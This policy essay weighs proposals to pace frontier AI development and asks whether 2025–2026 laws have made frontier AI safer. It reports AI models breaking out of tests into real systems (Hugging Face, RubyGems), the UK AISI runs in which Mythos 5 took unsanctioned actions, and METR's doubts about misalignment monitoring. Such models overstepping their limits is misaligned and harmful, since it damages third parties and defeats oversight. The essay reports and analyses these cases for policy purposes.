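On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures, including some from senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

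An open letter from frontier lab employees calls for the means to slow AI development later, but not for a slowdown now, which makes it much easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, according to a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September and that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. That month, the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also urged developers to work together on safety before racing ahead, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). The sponsors would have had less reason to write the letter if their laws had already slowed frontier AI considerably.

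Amodei followed up on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down enough to stay safe at the most dangerous stage. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

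The 90-day waiting period would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with their older models. Suppose a new model made research 20% faster, to take a hypothetical figure. Researchers using the old model would do in 90 days what would take 75 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be 45 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays when AI is speeding up AI research most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed. Constantin reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily and may extend that.

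David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small custom models inside businesses could not. He is right about fixed costs in general, but whether they would fall on small models depends on whom the law covers. A federal law with the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three state laws would miss most of the companies Sacks describes. Some safety advocates want rules for smaller models too, because people can download them and strip out the safeguards. His objection would apply more strongly to a law that included such rules.

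The waiting period is also an odd tool for regulatory capture, since it most affects the developer with the best model. It could still protect the leaders if it applied equally to everyone, because a rival three months behind would find it harder to catch up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic was leading the race and about to go public when Amodei made his first proposal. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. On this view, if Amodei's motives are the problem, outside regulators with real power are a better answer than fewer rules.

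The most influential argument in Washington is about China. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who later questioned the order against Anthropic, wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (Liccardo, 2026). President Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI, so his dispute with Liccardo and Trump is mostly about how much of the American lead to give up for safety.

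He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if every American developer did the same. The 15-day delay in the example above would use up 4% to 8%, but it would recur with every new model, so a developer with two such models a year would lose about a month annually. American developers could sustain that loss for a few years if Chinese developers don't speed up, and the lead would shrink more slowly if China accepted similar limits. The two governments have taken only a small step in that direction, with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

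## Whether regulation has made frontier AI safer

So far, regulation has produced fuller safety documents and better-informed regulators, but there are few documented cases of it changing how a frontier developer tests, secures or releases a model. Some of the most revealing outside checks of 2026 took place under voluntary agreements.

### What would count as evidence

A rule has made AI safer if it led a developer to run a test, fix a weakness or hold back a model when it otherwise wouldn't have, or if it spared people some harm. A new document alone doesn't meet this standard, because publishing the results of tests that a company already ran doesn't make the model less dangerous. Publication might improve safety later, for example if a critic notices a missing test and the company adds it, and the added test would then be evidence that the rule worked.

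Accidents that kill more than 50 people are too rare for a comparison of the years before and after a law to show whether it made frontier AI safer.

Defenders of S.B. 53 could say that this standard is premature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that S.B. 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks to improve later policies. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, and it suggests the easier test of whether the state has learned anything about those risks.

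### Frameworks before and after the laws

One of the findings in California's S.B. 53 is that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, although not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the finding. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. When it endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed.

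The laws probably led some companies to write fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by outside experts, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's new version covers manipulation and models used only inside the company. EU law treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and the three state laws require frameworks to cover internal use. Both additions therefore fit the laws, though they would have been sensible without them.

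On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with S.B. 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, would cover legal requirements, while its older policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law. It also argued that S.B. 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew.

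The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since publicly weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. S.B. 53 allows this because it lets companies choose what they promise. No state has passed a law requiring a pause at a fixed danger level, which would have been a much bigger intervention.

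The first public accusation under S.B. 53 also concerned a company's own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. According to Fortune, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. California sued OpenAI in November under statutes other than S.B. 53.

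An outside group had to notice the problem, as critics of the law had predicted. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than the verified compliance that safety requires. Still, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as bad publicity.

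### How outside experts grade the developers

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven experts graded each company from A to F. The final scores are averages of their grades. The table gives the grades overall and in two of the areas.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
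|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Between the two editions, California's law took effect and the deadline for EU enforcement came close, but only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Anthropic and xAI received very different grades, although they answer to the same authorities in California and Brussels. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. If the laws had made a large difference, the American companies, at least, would probably have improved together.

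Mistral, the only European company graded in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, came last, although it signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The institute gave it an F for its safety framework, and the review panel's first recommendation was to publish one. But the Code requires companies to show the full framework only to the AI Office, so Mistral could have a decent one that the graders never saw. The Index partly measures openness, so it will undervalue safety work that a company shows only to regulators.

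The grades also depend on the judgment of seven people, at least one of whom runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The panel can become stricter as models become more dangerous, so a company's grade could fall even if its practices improved. And the evidence stops two months before the AI Office could fine anyone. The Index is good evidence that the laws haven't brought every company up to a common standard, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

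Direct checks on compliance are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. It said outside compliance checks are scarce partly because most frameworks are new, companies publish little, and there are no standardised audits. It also cited a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

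### What incident reports told regulators

S.B. 53's reporting requirement fell short in the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and California said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

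The letter that fifteen attorneys general, including Iowa's, sent OpenAI in August shows how little officials knew. They took their facts from public sources, namely press reports and Hugging Face's interim technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent.

Regulators learned more once they started asking questions. California found out about more than 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI, and the European Commission established that OpenAI had failed to report the RubyGems incident. The RubyGems case is the closest thing to a test of the EU's reporting duty, and it shows that the duty doesn't guarantee a report. No public record connects either discovery to a specific safety improvement. California has asked a court to order changes to how OpenAI runs its tests, but the case is only weeks old.

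OpenAI responded to the breach by asking California to strengthen S.B. 53, a law the company had lobbied against in 2025. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and California can judge the proposal without deciding between them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote S.B. 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill, S.B. 1047. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

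Confidential reports to California may also have led to improvements that outsiders can't see.

### Whether outside testers got more access

Under the EU Code, developers are expected to use outside evaluators or justify not using them. US state lawmakers considered going further by making third-party evaluation mandatory. According to CSIS, New York dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California's legislature added it to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

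Access for independent testers did grow in 2026, mainly through voluntary agreements. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has worked with several developers. The terms of its agreements with them vary a lot:

- In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.
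- Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it, without pay. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.
- On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto METR's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

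The October agreement came seven weeks after the AI Office asked leading developers whether they allow independent testing. The question may have encouraged Anthropic, but METR's work with the company started long before, and neither has credited the EU. No developer is publicly known to have refused outside testers until the Code required it to admit them.

The agreements have produced the kind of evidence the laws were meant to produce. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others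 of similar severity. METR's role was indirect, but Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it was preparing transcripts for an outside reader.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests. This change addressed a risk that the test itself had created, and no statute was involved.

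### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of catastrophic risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on the danger of models automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the section.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without the wider access announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

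Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

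This makes it harder to credit regulation with the current low risk. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk will rise as they improve, whatever developers promise in their frameworks. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that the case for a frontier model's safety typically rests on what the model is unable to do.

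METR had much better access for its next review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. The public therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning. The AI Office could do so for models on the EU market, because it has a legal right to the unredacted evidence.

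### Pressure on a single product

The clearest changes came when an authority objected to something specific. Ofcom, for example, got X to repair a faulty age check. X's restrictions on Grok in January are harder to attribute to regulators alone.

The best candidate for a safety improvement that regulation brought about in a frontier model is the classifier Anthropic built for Fable 5 while the Commerce Department was keeping the model off the market. Anthropic would probably have fixed a known weakness anyway, so the order's main effect was probably to make the fix faster and perhaps more thorough.

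OpenAI's changes for younger users had several possible causes. One was unusually direct pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who told its board in September 2025 that safe deployment was part of the company's charitable mission and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

These cases suggest that regulatory pressure works best when a fault is visible and has a known fix, such as a faulty age check on X. Regulators can't order developers to repair misalignment in the same way, because nobody knows how to do that reliably.

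### Whether compliance gets in the way of safety work

Some critics think regulatory overhead makes AI less safe. They argue that paperwork takes safety staff away from their work, that lawyers weaken companies' promises, and that companies will disclose less if every admission leads to a subpoena.

The argument that regulation takes staff away from safety work is most convincing after an incident, when the engineers who have to rebuild a failed test environment also have to help answer questions from several authorities. Yet no developer has said that an inquiry delayed a fix. For routine compliance, The Future Society's estimate includes two researchers working for three months on each model. A hypothetical developer with four new models a year and 100 safety staff would need two researcher-years annually, or 2% of the team's time. If the estimate is five times too low, the share would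 be 10%, a significant burden. But the estimate assumes that the researchers would run additional tests, so much of their time would still go to safety work.

Regulatory duties could take up all the time of a very small safety team, such as the one xAI reportedly had for most of 2025. The obvious remedy is to hire more people.

There is better evidence that regulation has made developers' wording more cautious. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns developers that misleading statements in their frameworks may now lead to civil liability, which gives their lawyers a reason to tone down the language. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, has criticised Anthropic for creating a compliance framework that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. In the exchange that followed, Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility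 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Calvin also pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, a description the company later backed away from.

The law therefore seems to have encouraged at least one developer to promise less in the document that binds it. A counterargument is that a modest promise backed by a penalty can be more useful than an ambitious promise that has no penalty. Four companies weakened their pledges to pause and faced little more than a worse grade and public criticism. Anthropic also kept its voluntary policy public, so adding a second document did not reduce the information available to readers.

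The evidence so far suggests that regulatory scrutiny has not made companies disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported their summer incidents, although California law did not require them to. In August, when regulators were already asking questions, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, explains that it revealed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's misuse classifiers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company afraid of investigators would have left out much of this.

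Companies may become less willing to disclose break-ins that nobody else has noticed. Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI came after these disclosures, and its competitors have seen disclosure lead to a series of state investigations. A narrow reporting duty won't stop a company from keeping quiet. A broader duty would help if someone was likely to find out, because silence would itself be a violation and the company wouldn't gain from it.

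Regulation can require paperwork that takes time without reducing risk. For example, Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) never assessed Grok. A company that writes its own assessment can decide what to leave out, so the report's value depends on whether anyone checks it.

### The evidence still to come

Several of the checks that the laws require haven't happened yet.

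| Report or audit | Expected | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT | Due to the Commission around the end of December 2026; public perhaps in early 2028 | Which risks OpenAI found and what it did about them |
| California's first summary of incident reports | 2027 | How many critical incidents developers reported, without names |
| First independent DSA audit of ChatGPT | During 2027 or soon after; public perhaps in early 2028 | Whether OpenAI met its duties for the service |
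| New York's first incident report | From 2028 | The same as California's, under a shorter deadline |
| First Illinois audits | From January 2028; summaries within 30 days of the developer receiving the audit | Whether developers follow their own frameworks |
| Illinois's first incident report | By January 2029 | Incidents reported to a third state |

California's summary may be the least informative, because it could show a total of zero even for a year as eventful as 2026. The ChatGPT audit will deal with risks to users and will probably cover little about models that escape from tests.

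The Illinois audits are the most promising source of evidence, but the first round can't show whether the law improved anything, because nobody carried out a comparable audit before it. If auditors find lapses in the first round and find in the second that developers have fixed them, that would be good evidence that the law had an effect. The audits are yearly and start in 2028, so that comparison won't be possible until 2029.
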